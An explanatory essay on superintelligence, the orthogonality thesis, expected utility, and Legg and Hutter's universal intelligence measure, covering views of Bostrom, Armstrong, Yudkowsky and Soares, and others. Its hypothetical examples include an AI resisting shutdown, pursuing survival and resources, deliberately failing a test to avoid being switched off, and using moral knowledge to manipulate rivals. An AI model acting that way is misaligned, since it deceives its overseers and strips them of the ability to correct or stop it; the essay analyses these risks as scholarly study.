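# Superintelligence and the Gap Between Skill at Reaching Goals and the Worth of Goals

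## Means, ends and the idea of a superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers and computer scientists use the idea to work out what very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might do and how dangerous it might be. For this purpose they usually understand intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, and treat the question of which goals are worth having as separate. Critics think this division leaves out part of intelligence.

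In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. Suppose this agent is better than any human at choosing plans and at forecasting the tides, the price of electricity, and the moves of officials who would like to switch it off. It has no use for the total once it has it, yet it would give up anything else in the world for a more exact figure. Is it a highly intelligent agent with a worthless goal, or does it lack the part of intelligence that lets a person see that a project is not worth the trouble?

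Whether "superintelligence" includes good judgment about which goals are worth pursuing is partly a question of definition, and a writer can settle that part by saying how they use the word. But a definition can't settle whether a real machine could become extraordinarily good at achieving goals without getting any better at judging which ones are worth pursuing. Bostrom holds that it could. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

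### Final goals, instrumental goals and two kinds of rationality

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The sand-counter's final goal is the count. It may also want sieves, a boat and a steady supply of power, but these are instrumental goals, pursued because they help achieve a further goal. If the agent learns that the sieves are useless, it stops wanting them, and Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely in this way. It is much less clear whether learning more could also change a final goal.

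Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" broadly, to include causes of an end (flicking a switch to light a room), parts of it (playing one measure of a sonata), preconditions for it (registering for a conference in order to attend), and acts that only make it more likely. Ends-rationality is choosing or revising the ends themselves on the basis of reasons. Nearly everyone accepts that instrumental rationality exists, but philosophers disagree about whether ends-rationality does too.

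The encyclopedia illustrates the disagreement with a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his desires and beliefs perfectly. According to a desire-based theory, what people ought to do depends on what would best satisfy their strongest desires, so the madman ought to press the button. According to a value-based theory, the ends people have reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of their desires, so presumably he ought not to. Value-based theories fit well with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Defenders of both kinds of theory can agree that the madman is coherent, but they disagree about whether he is making a mistake.

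### Hume and Weber

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reason by itself can neither move anyone to act nor oppose a passion. Reason discovers how ideas are related and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic matters to him only for that purpose. Someone indifferent to both a cause and its effect has no practical interest in learning that one produces the other. Hume adds that a passion such as anger does not represent anything, any more than thirst or height does, so it cannot be false and therefore cannot conflict with reason. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and accepts that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

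Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he says, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable, not the passion. A superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach makes neither mistake, since the beach exists and its counting methods work.

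Philosophers often call the view that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality "Humean", but Hume himself probably did not hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many scholars read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, and it uses a case from John Broome to show why Hume's account is a poor theory of instrumental rationality. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. None of his beliefs is false, so Hume's account gives no grounds for criticising him, yet he plainly fails to take the means to his end. Similarly, however well the sand-counter forecasts, it is not even instrumentally rational until it acts on its forecasts.

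The sociologist Max Weber drew a different distinction in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, to explain what people do. People act in an instrumentally rational way (*zweckrational*) when they weigh ends, means and side effects, including how important different ends are relative to each other. They act in a value-rational way (*wertrational*) when they consciously believe that some form of conduct has absolute value and follow it for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. Weber's examples include people who follow duty, honour or a religious call regardless of the harm to themselves. People often combine the two. Jon Elster, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), describes feuding societies where revenge is an unconditional duty but the avenger pursues it with great tactical skill.

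Weber's value rationality differs from ends-rationality. It means conscious and consistent devotion to a value, whether or not the value deserves it. An agent that counted grains of sand out of sacred duty could be value-rational in his sense. Anyone who thinks this agent lacks a part of intelligence therefore needs a standard for judging ends, which neither Hume nor Weber supplies.

### Expected utility

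Decision theorists have put the instrumental side of the matter into a formula. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

Here P(o|a) is the probability that outcome *o* follows if the agent does *a*. U is the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Σ means adding up the products over all the outcomes. The result is an average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities (Briggs 2014, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest average.

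Suppose an island council has a budget for one year and three plans for spending it. Plan A buys scanning machines for the beach, Plan C pays for a campaign against the mosquitoes that spread dengue fever, and Plan B splits the money between the two. The council has two advisers. The Counter wants a full count of the sand, and the Medic wants an end to the fever. They have read the same reports and agree on every probability. To keep the sums short, assume the year ends with a full count, an end to the fever, or neither, but not both. Each adviser's utility function gives 100 to the outcome that adviser wants and 0 to the other two.

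| Plan | P(full count) | P(end to fever) | P(neither) | EU for the Counter | EU for the Medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scanners | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | 10 |
| B: split | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50 | 40 |
| C: mosquitoes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 | 70 |

For the Counter, Plan A comes to 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 80. For the Medic the same plan comes to 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 10. The Counter ranks the plans A, B, C and the Medic ranks them C, B, A, although they do not differ over a single forecast. (Comparing the Counter's 80 with the Medic's 70 would be a mistake. Multiply all of the Medic's utilities by ten and its choices stay the same.)

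The advisers then learn from a new report that the scanners clog in wet sand. Both cut the probability of a full count under Plan A from 0.8 to 0.3 and raise the probability of neither outcome to 0.6. Plan A is now worth 30 to the Counter, which switches to Plan B. The values the Medic assigns to the plans do not change. Better forecasting has changed the Counter's recommendation but not its final goal. Hume described the same process when he wrote that he stops being willing to perform an action as a means once he discovers that it does not lead to the good he wanted.

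P represents an agent's forecasts and U represents how it values outcomes. An agent with perfect probabilities would still need a utility function, and the formula doesn't specify where that function comes from. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that if U expresses an agent's ends, maximising expected utility looks like a natural requirement of instrumental rationality. Some theorists instead read the theory as requiring preferences to be coherent, with U summarising preferences that meet this requirement. Thoma notes that on this reading, too, the theory doesn't prescribe specific ends. It only rules out certain combinations of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

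The formula also doesn't specify where P comes from, which is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable and which desires are appropriate. Elster thinks this account requires too little of beliefs. Somebody who wants to kill a man, and believes that sticking a pin in a doll will do it, maximises expected utility by sticking in the pin. Elster would hardly call this rational, because the belief is so plainly ill-founded. His statement of the standard model therefore requires that beliefs rest on the available information and that the agent gather a sensible amount of it. He adds no such requirement for desires, so he counts the wish to kill as possibly immoral but not irrational.

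Much of the dispute about the sand-counter arises because theorists set standards of evidence for P in the formula but set no standards for U. Defenders of ends-rationality hold that standards apply to U as well, and that an agent with a foolish utility function has gone wrong in much the same way as the man with the doll. The formula is compatible with both positions, so nobody can use it to show that goals cannot be rational or irrational.

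P and U also don't stay wholly separate in a working agent. In Elster's model, desires may not shape beliefs directly, since that would be wishful thinking, but they may influence how much information the agent collects. The example stipulates that the Counter and the Medic share every forecast, but left to themselves, the Counter would soon know a lot about sand and the Medic a lot about mosquitoes.

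Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. The Counter and the Medic, for example, would both welcome a larger budget and have reason to avoid being dismissed before their work is done.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

Writers on intelligent machines distinguished aims from ability before "superintelligence" became the settled term. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician Irving John Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give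 the machines the aim of serving human beings, so he evidently did not expect that aim to come with the ability.

Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, setting off an intelligence explosion. Good was hopeful about this, and he opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. His definition doesn't list the intellectual activities, but if working out what is worth wanting is one of them, as moral philosophers presumably think, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than they do, though that leaves open whether it would care about the answer.

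In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom first defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is much better than the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom" and social skills. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can perform tasks that no individual could, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he again included wisdom in what he meant by "intelligence", along with capacities such as creativity and social intuition.

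In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He need not have changed his mind, because the two papers address different questions. In 1998 he was estimating when machines would outperform the human brain, and a broad list of human strengths is a sensible standard for that. By 2012 he was asking what such machines would be motivated to do, and he could not include wisdom about goals in the definition without assuming part of the answer.

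The narrower usage was also closer to how AI researchers already worked. According to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the field had concentrated for about twenty years on agents that perceive and act in an environment, and its criterion of intelligence was related to statistical and economic notions of rationality. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wanted to drop the word "intelligence" because of its associations. They report that laypeople link intelligence with being careful and reliable and see it as opposed to dishonesty, and that Chinese conceptions of it include modesty. None of these traits follows from being good at achieving goals. They proposed "machine superoptimizer" instead, for a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments.

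The new term did not catch on, and the 2014 definition uses the old one. This definition is broad again, requiring superiority in virtually all domains of interest, but it no longer mentions wisdom by name. The sand-counter easily passes the 2012 test but would probably fail the 1998 one, since few people would credit general wisdom to someone who would trade everything else in the world for a more exact count of sand. Whether it meets the 2014 definition depends on whether judging ends is a domain of interest, and whether doing that well takes more than producing good arguments about what others should want.

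## The case for defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly mainly because the narrow concept helps people predict what a machine will do. Suppose engineers plan to dredge the beach on Boracay and want to know how the sand-counter will react. They need to know its goal and how well it forecasts and plans. They don't need to know whether the count is worth having, because the machine will try to stop them either way. Bostrom accepts that whether a system behaves prudently or morally can matter for other purposes, but he warns that such questions should not lead anyone to overlook the possibility of a system that fails these standards and is still very powerful.

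Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than skill at reaching goals. Derek Parfit, for example, thought certain preferences were irrational in themselves, however well the person holding them plans. Bostrom takes no position on this. He assumes only that an agent with such a preference can still be intelligent, and he states his thesis in terms of intelligence so that it does not depend on whether Parfit was right.

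This argument works only if forecasters can ignore the worth of goals. If minds tended to drop worthless goals as they became more capable, anyone predicting the sand-counter's behavior would first have to decide whether counting sand is worthless. So the definition is as useful as Bostrom says only if something like the orthogonality thesis is true.

### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

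Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent. His thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Almost every point then represents a logically possible agent, including an extremely intelligent one whose final goal is to count sand.

Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold very complex motivations. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's goal, and that takes some processing power. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

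Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, is blunter about the exceptions and calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He also points out that any agent can be made stupider, so the only real dispute is about highly intelligent agents. His restricted thesis is that such agents can exist with more or less any final goal, such as counting the sand on one beach, as long as the goal is feasibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

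Both versions concern only which agents are possible, not which are likely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, explains that the thesis is only that possible designs include both paperclip-making AIs and nice ones. It contrasts this with "inevitabilist" claims, such as the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing.

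Hume's theory that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would support the thesis. If he is right, the sand-counter could come to believe that ending the dengue fever on its island would be good and still have no inclination to do anything about it. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it.

One possibility is that beliefs about what is good do motivate, but other desires are stronger. The sand-counter would feel some pull towards fighting the fever but keep counting because it wants the count more. Alternatively, an agent might never acquire the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it, however intelligent it is. It could know everything about mosquitoes and never form the belief that people ought to get rid of them. Lastly, it might be possible to build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief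 or desire, in which case a theory about how beliefs produce desires would not apply to it.

Bostrom gives a similar reply to moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation, or a reason, to do it. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully comprehends them is bound to act on them, an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

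The first of the three replies seems the most secure. It allows for both the belief and the motivation, and most people have failed to do something they knew they ought to do. Only someone who thinks moral judgments always outweigh other desires can reject it. The second reply is weaker if "superintelligence" has its broad 2014 meaning. Philosophers form beliefs about what ought to happen, and it would be odd if an intellect far better than theirs never formed any. The reply is easier to accept on the narrow definition, but that definition is the one in dispute.

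### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt to make this kind of definition precise is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Robert Sternberg, for instance, defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life within your sociocultural context. Legg and Hutter noticed that the definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment, that success implies a goal, which the definitions leave open, and that the emphasis on learning implies an environment the individual does not fully know. They combined these points into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

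Alfred Binet's view fits less neatly than the other nine. Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, thought the fundamental faculty was judgment, or "good sense". Good sense ordinarily includes knowing what is not worth the trouble, which is a judgment about goals. But he also called it practical sense and the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances, so he may have meant only skill at choosing means.

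Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes the agent's past observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that produces the agent's next observation and its next reward, a number between 0 and 1. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ.

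K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They call the sum of the weighted rewards, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

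A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. In the first, two coins are tossed and the agent guesses how many will land heads. In the second, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. The numbers are invented, and the shortest program for chess would be far longer than the ten bits used here.

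| Environment | K | Weight | V for a general learner | V for a chess machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slide | 5 | 0.031 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner's score is 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.031 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.119. The chess machine scores about 0.029, although it plays perfect chess and the learner plays badly. Legg and Hutter likewise give a very low universal intelligence to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, because it can only play chess.

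AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, is at the other extreme. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can have a higher Υ. But no program can calculate K for every environment, so no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact Υ.

### The environment supplies the goal

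Each environment μ in the formula includes the rules for giving out reward, so the formula has no separate symbol for a goal. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. They also could not rely on explaining the goal in words, because animals such as dogs and cats would not understand. So they used a reward signal, much as a trainer uses treats. In a narrow sense, every agent they measure has the same fixed goal, to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what the agent must do to get it.

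An agent's score can't depend on its choice of goals, because it never chooses any. This shows that one can define a precise and very general quantity without mentioning how well an agent chooses goals, though choosing goals well could still be part of intelligence.

An agent that already has a final goal of its own can get a score that doesn't reflect its intelligence. Suppose the sand-counter plays the coin game and both coins always land heads. A player who guesses 0, 1 or 2 at random will be right about a third of the time. If the sand-counter has no use for the reward, it may do no better than that. If it can spend the reward on sieves, it will spot the pattern and win almost every round. And if it suspects that the testers will switch off any machine that does too well, it may spot the pattern and lose every round on purpose, which takes just as much understanding as winning.

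Legg and Hutter allow for this when they describe the random agent as the least intelligent "among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) similarly notes that, in tests of prediction, an agent that mispredicts on purpose does worse than a blind guesser with zero intelligence. So the same sand-counter could score high, low or worse than random, depending on what use it has for the reward.

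Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the measure covers only agents whose utility is the environment's reward, because judging each agent by its own utility function would favour agents that simply have high utility values. Suppose the island council hired a third adviser whose utility function gave 100 to every outcome. Judged by that function, the adviser would get a perfect score whatever it recommended. External rewards put agents on one scale but leave out those that want something else.

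Legg and Hutter thought a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They made the goal system part of the environment for convenience. They did not want the agent to control its own rewards, since a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a human taking drugs. In the three-part framework, the sand-counter is a general learner attached to a goal system that rewards accurate counts. The same learner attached to a goal system that rewards each case of fever prevented would be a public health officer. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis clearly, but it is only one possible design, and human minds may not divide so cleanly into a learner and a goal system.

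Most technical criticism of the measure concerns the weights. K depends on which computer runs the programs, and Hibbard proved that for any single environment, there is a reference computer on which every agent's Υ is as close as you like to half of its V in that environment. Universal intelligence could therefore depend almost entirely on skill at a trivial task, such as counting sand. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

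This shows that a single score for skill at reaching goals "in general" requires a decision about how much each goal counts, though it is not a reason to stop separating skill from the worth of goals. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so an environment that rewards something trivial can easily outweigh one that rewards curing a disease.

### Prediction and steering

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a rough definition by which an entity is more intelligent the better its chances of getting what it wants through its actions, judged by the information its senses have given it. This definition uses the entity's own goals, so the sand-counter no longer seems unintelligent when it ignores the coins. But it gives no common scale for comparing machines with different goals.

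Russell agrees with Legg and Hutter that luck should not count as intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points at one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

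Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they explain why they think the two behave differently as a machine improves.

Predictions can be checked against what happens and scored so that honesty gives the best average result. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue and a 20 per cent chance that it is grey. If its score is the probability it gave to the colour that turns up, reporting those figures scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but claiming to be certain of blue scores 0.8, so the rule encourages exaggeration. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster gets the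 best average score by reporting its true 80 per cent, and claiming certainty and being wrong brings an infinite penalty. Because everyone is predicting the same reality, Yudkowsky and Soares expect good predictors with the same information to make much the same predictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Steering has what they call a free parameter, the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite outcomes. In *Orthogonality*, a dialogue on their site, intelligent birds have evolved to feel that the number of stones in a nest ought to be prime, so that thirteen is correct and nine is not. One bird says that an alien that steers towards something else isn't disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct.

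They do not think a real machine contains one module for predicting and another for steering. To predict the physical world well, a machine may have to design experiments, and if it finds halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, it has to change its plans. Predicting well therefore requires steering, but they think this leaves open which destination the machine steers toward.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. But neither the theorem nor the expected utility formula rules out that some utility functions are better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that no goal is objectively correct, which a moral realist would deny.

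Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on that premise. Engineers can score a machine's forecasts automatically, so adding computing power and data tends to correct its mistakes. But there is no simple score, safe from gaming, for how far a machine is trying to do what people think is good. So even if some goals really are better than others, training that makes a machine more accurate won't necessarily improve its goals.

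Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, choose the definition because it is useful. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they apply "intelligence" to capabilities rather than to the inner processes that produce them. An AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have an enormous effect on the world, even if people protested, perhaps correctly under some definitions, that it was not truly intelligent.

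### What a denier must call impossible

Armstrong would rather not use the word "intelligence" at all, because he thinks it has too many connotations. He prefers "efficiency", by which he means the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the usual terms because they are well established, but asks readers to treat "superintelligence" as another name for a superefficient algorithm. (Legg and Hutter differ from him about resources. They leave them out of the definition on the grounds that a rat with human problem-solving ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.)

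Armstrong mainly argues against convergence, the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. The change of word makes this claim sound less plausible. He says it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He borrows an online commentator's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The contrast is effective, but the two claims differ. Someone who expects rational beings to agree about morality means more by "rational" than "efficient", and need not expect morality from chess computers.

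Armstrong's arguments proper begin with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI will pursue whatever its reward signal rewards, and one can attach a reward signal to any measurable goal. Since no computer could run AIXI, Armstrong then imagines an agent of that kind, with unlimited resources, given the task of designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue its goal efficiently. If the designer could succeed, such a machine is possible even though the designer is not.

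He then turns the question round and asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. For at least one goal G, the denier must hold that:

- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources that wanted G could not design one;
- a highly motivated human society could not design one in a million years, even with vast resources and a thorough knowledge of AI;
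- a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts, and nor could any alien society;
- no pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He admits that they all follow from the first, so the list adds no independent evidence, but he uses it to show how much the first claim commits a person to. He thinks, with good reason, that the claim about human societies conflicts most plainly with what we know of human nature. If a tyrant threatened to destroy a country unless it counted the sand on its beaches, the country would train surveyors, build machines and do the job well.

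The citizens would still think the count was pointless, though, and would count only as a means to their final goal of survival. Armstrong answers by putting the tyrant and the citizens into one machine. One part, which can be quite simple, checks whether the count is progressing and punishes or erases the rest if it is not. The other part is intelligent and wants above all to survive. From outside, the whole machine is an efficient sand-counter. It also has the goal of counting by Armstrong's informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A critic can reply that the intelligent part does not care about sand and the part that does is stupid, so the machine is not an example of an intelligent mind that wants the count for its own sake. This reply makes little difference to anyone worried about what the machine will do.

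Armstrong's arguments about machines of roughly human ability are more direct. He thinks that if engineers can build such a machine, they can probably give it any goal that a human has had, including those of saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and instinctive accountants. Engineers could then make these goals more extreme, for instance by rewarding a saintly machine for ever more saintly behaviour, or could build an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans.

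He considers superhuman machines the most vulnerable part of his case, because whatever process produces them might be unable to give them certain goals. He argues against convergence on the grounds that designers want their machine to share their goals. If they suspected that it would drift towards morality or anything else, they would try to prevent it, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. He also questions why machines that miss their designers' goals should all miss in the same direction, when errors and accidents might just as well scatter their goals more widely. He concedes that these arguments work less well against the milder claim that superhuman machines cannot have some large categories of goals.

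Armstrong's best argument is probably the one about oracles. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if the council bought scanners. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to count sand. The machine asks the oracle what each possible plan would lead to and picks the one that gives the best count. Together they make a superintelligent sand-counter. Anyone who denies that such a thing could exist must also deny that oracles could. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that oracles are impossible, since every superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its actions. A denier would have to say that this ability disappears as soon as someone tries to use it for the wrong goal.

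The argument assumes that an oracle would answer anyone's questions, for any purpose. Someone who thinks that understanding the world well also changes what a mind cares about could suppose that the oracle would sometimes refuse. But an oracle that refused would be doing more than answering accurately, so they would need to explain why nobody could build one that only answered accurately.

Armstrong defends only a weaker version of the thesis for machines that people could actually build. Under this version, high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. He thinks this has nearly all the practical implications of the stronger thesis.

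### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) examines three ways intelligence might tend to make machines kind, even if a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence is possible. It finds each one either insufficient or unlikely to work unless someone deliberately designs for it.

A clever machine might treat people well because doing so helps it reach its goals. Shopkeepers are polite to customers who can go elsewhere, and a machine that depended on humans for electricity and repairs would have similar reasons. According to *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), a summary of a talk by Fox, this kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. The sand-counter, for example, would lose its reason to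 treat the island's electricity company well once it had its own power station.

The second route is a lasting disposition. People who begin by being honest because it is good for business often come to value honesty for itself, and then stay honest when nobody is looking. A machine might change in the same way while it still needed human help. A wiki article on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, cites Fox and Shulman in arguing that a sufficiently powerful machine is unlikely to change like this, because replacing its final goals would generally make it less likely to achieve them. This reply holds only if agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals unchanged.

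A machine might also value human welfare for its own sake from the start, or come to do so without seeking any advantage. Fox argued in his talk that neither simple nor complex goals need lead to this. Bostrom gives a reason not to expect it by default. An evolved alien species might well care about injury or its offspring, and a social one might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

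The replies to the first two routes assume a machine much more powerful than the people around it. A machine that still needed human help would have a reason to behave well, and perhaps to make lasting commitments that others could verify.

### What the definition leaves out

Under this definition, intelligence can include knowledge of morality, though not judgment about which goals are worth having. A machine that is good at predicting people has to know what they think is right, what they will be ashamed of and which arguments will persuade them. Hibbard expects advanced AI systems to learn about laws, morality and ethical theories, and compares them to people with antisocial personality disorder, who know social norms but often use them to predict and manipulate others. In the expected utility formula, this knowledge improves P without changing U. An instrumentally intelligent sand-counter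 could therefore write an excellent essay on why nobody should devote their life to counting sand, and use it to discourage a rival.

Legg and Hutter count other qualities that people associate with intelligence, such as consciousness, emotion and creativity, only so far as they affect performance. They would even accept as intelligent a machine that looked up its answers in an unfeasibly large table, provided it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. Anyone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding will find this perverse. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not know how to define an understanding that has no measurable effect on what a machine can do.

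The definition also can't be used to predict which goals real machines will have. Armstrong notes that particular teams, with their own methods and purposes, will build the first AIs and will probably aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to these designers that they will have to work carefully to instil the goals they value. Bostrom suggests predicting a machine's final goal from what its designers wanted and how competent they were or, if they made it by copying a human brain, from what that person cared about.

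## The objection that the risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence broadly, by comparing it with people in virtually all domains of interest, but in his orthogonality thesis "intelligence" means only skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI needs both meanings and therefore fails. (An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction.) They reconstruct the argument as follows:

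- Premise 1, the singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
- Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis: an agent can have any goals, whatever its level of intelligence.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on some reading. They doubt that the conclusion follows. Premise 1 is plausible if one imagines something like Good's ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine would have what people have, only more of it, and Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. Premise 2 is plausible because a search for good plans can serve any goal, and they call skill at that search instrumental intelligence. If *g* stands for general and *i* for instrumental, the argument becomes:

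- Premise 1*: superintelligent(g) AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
- Premise 2*: an agent can have any goals, whatever its level of intelligence(i).
- Conclusion*: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent(g,i) AI.

The two premises are now about different things, so both could be true and the conclusion false.

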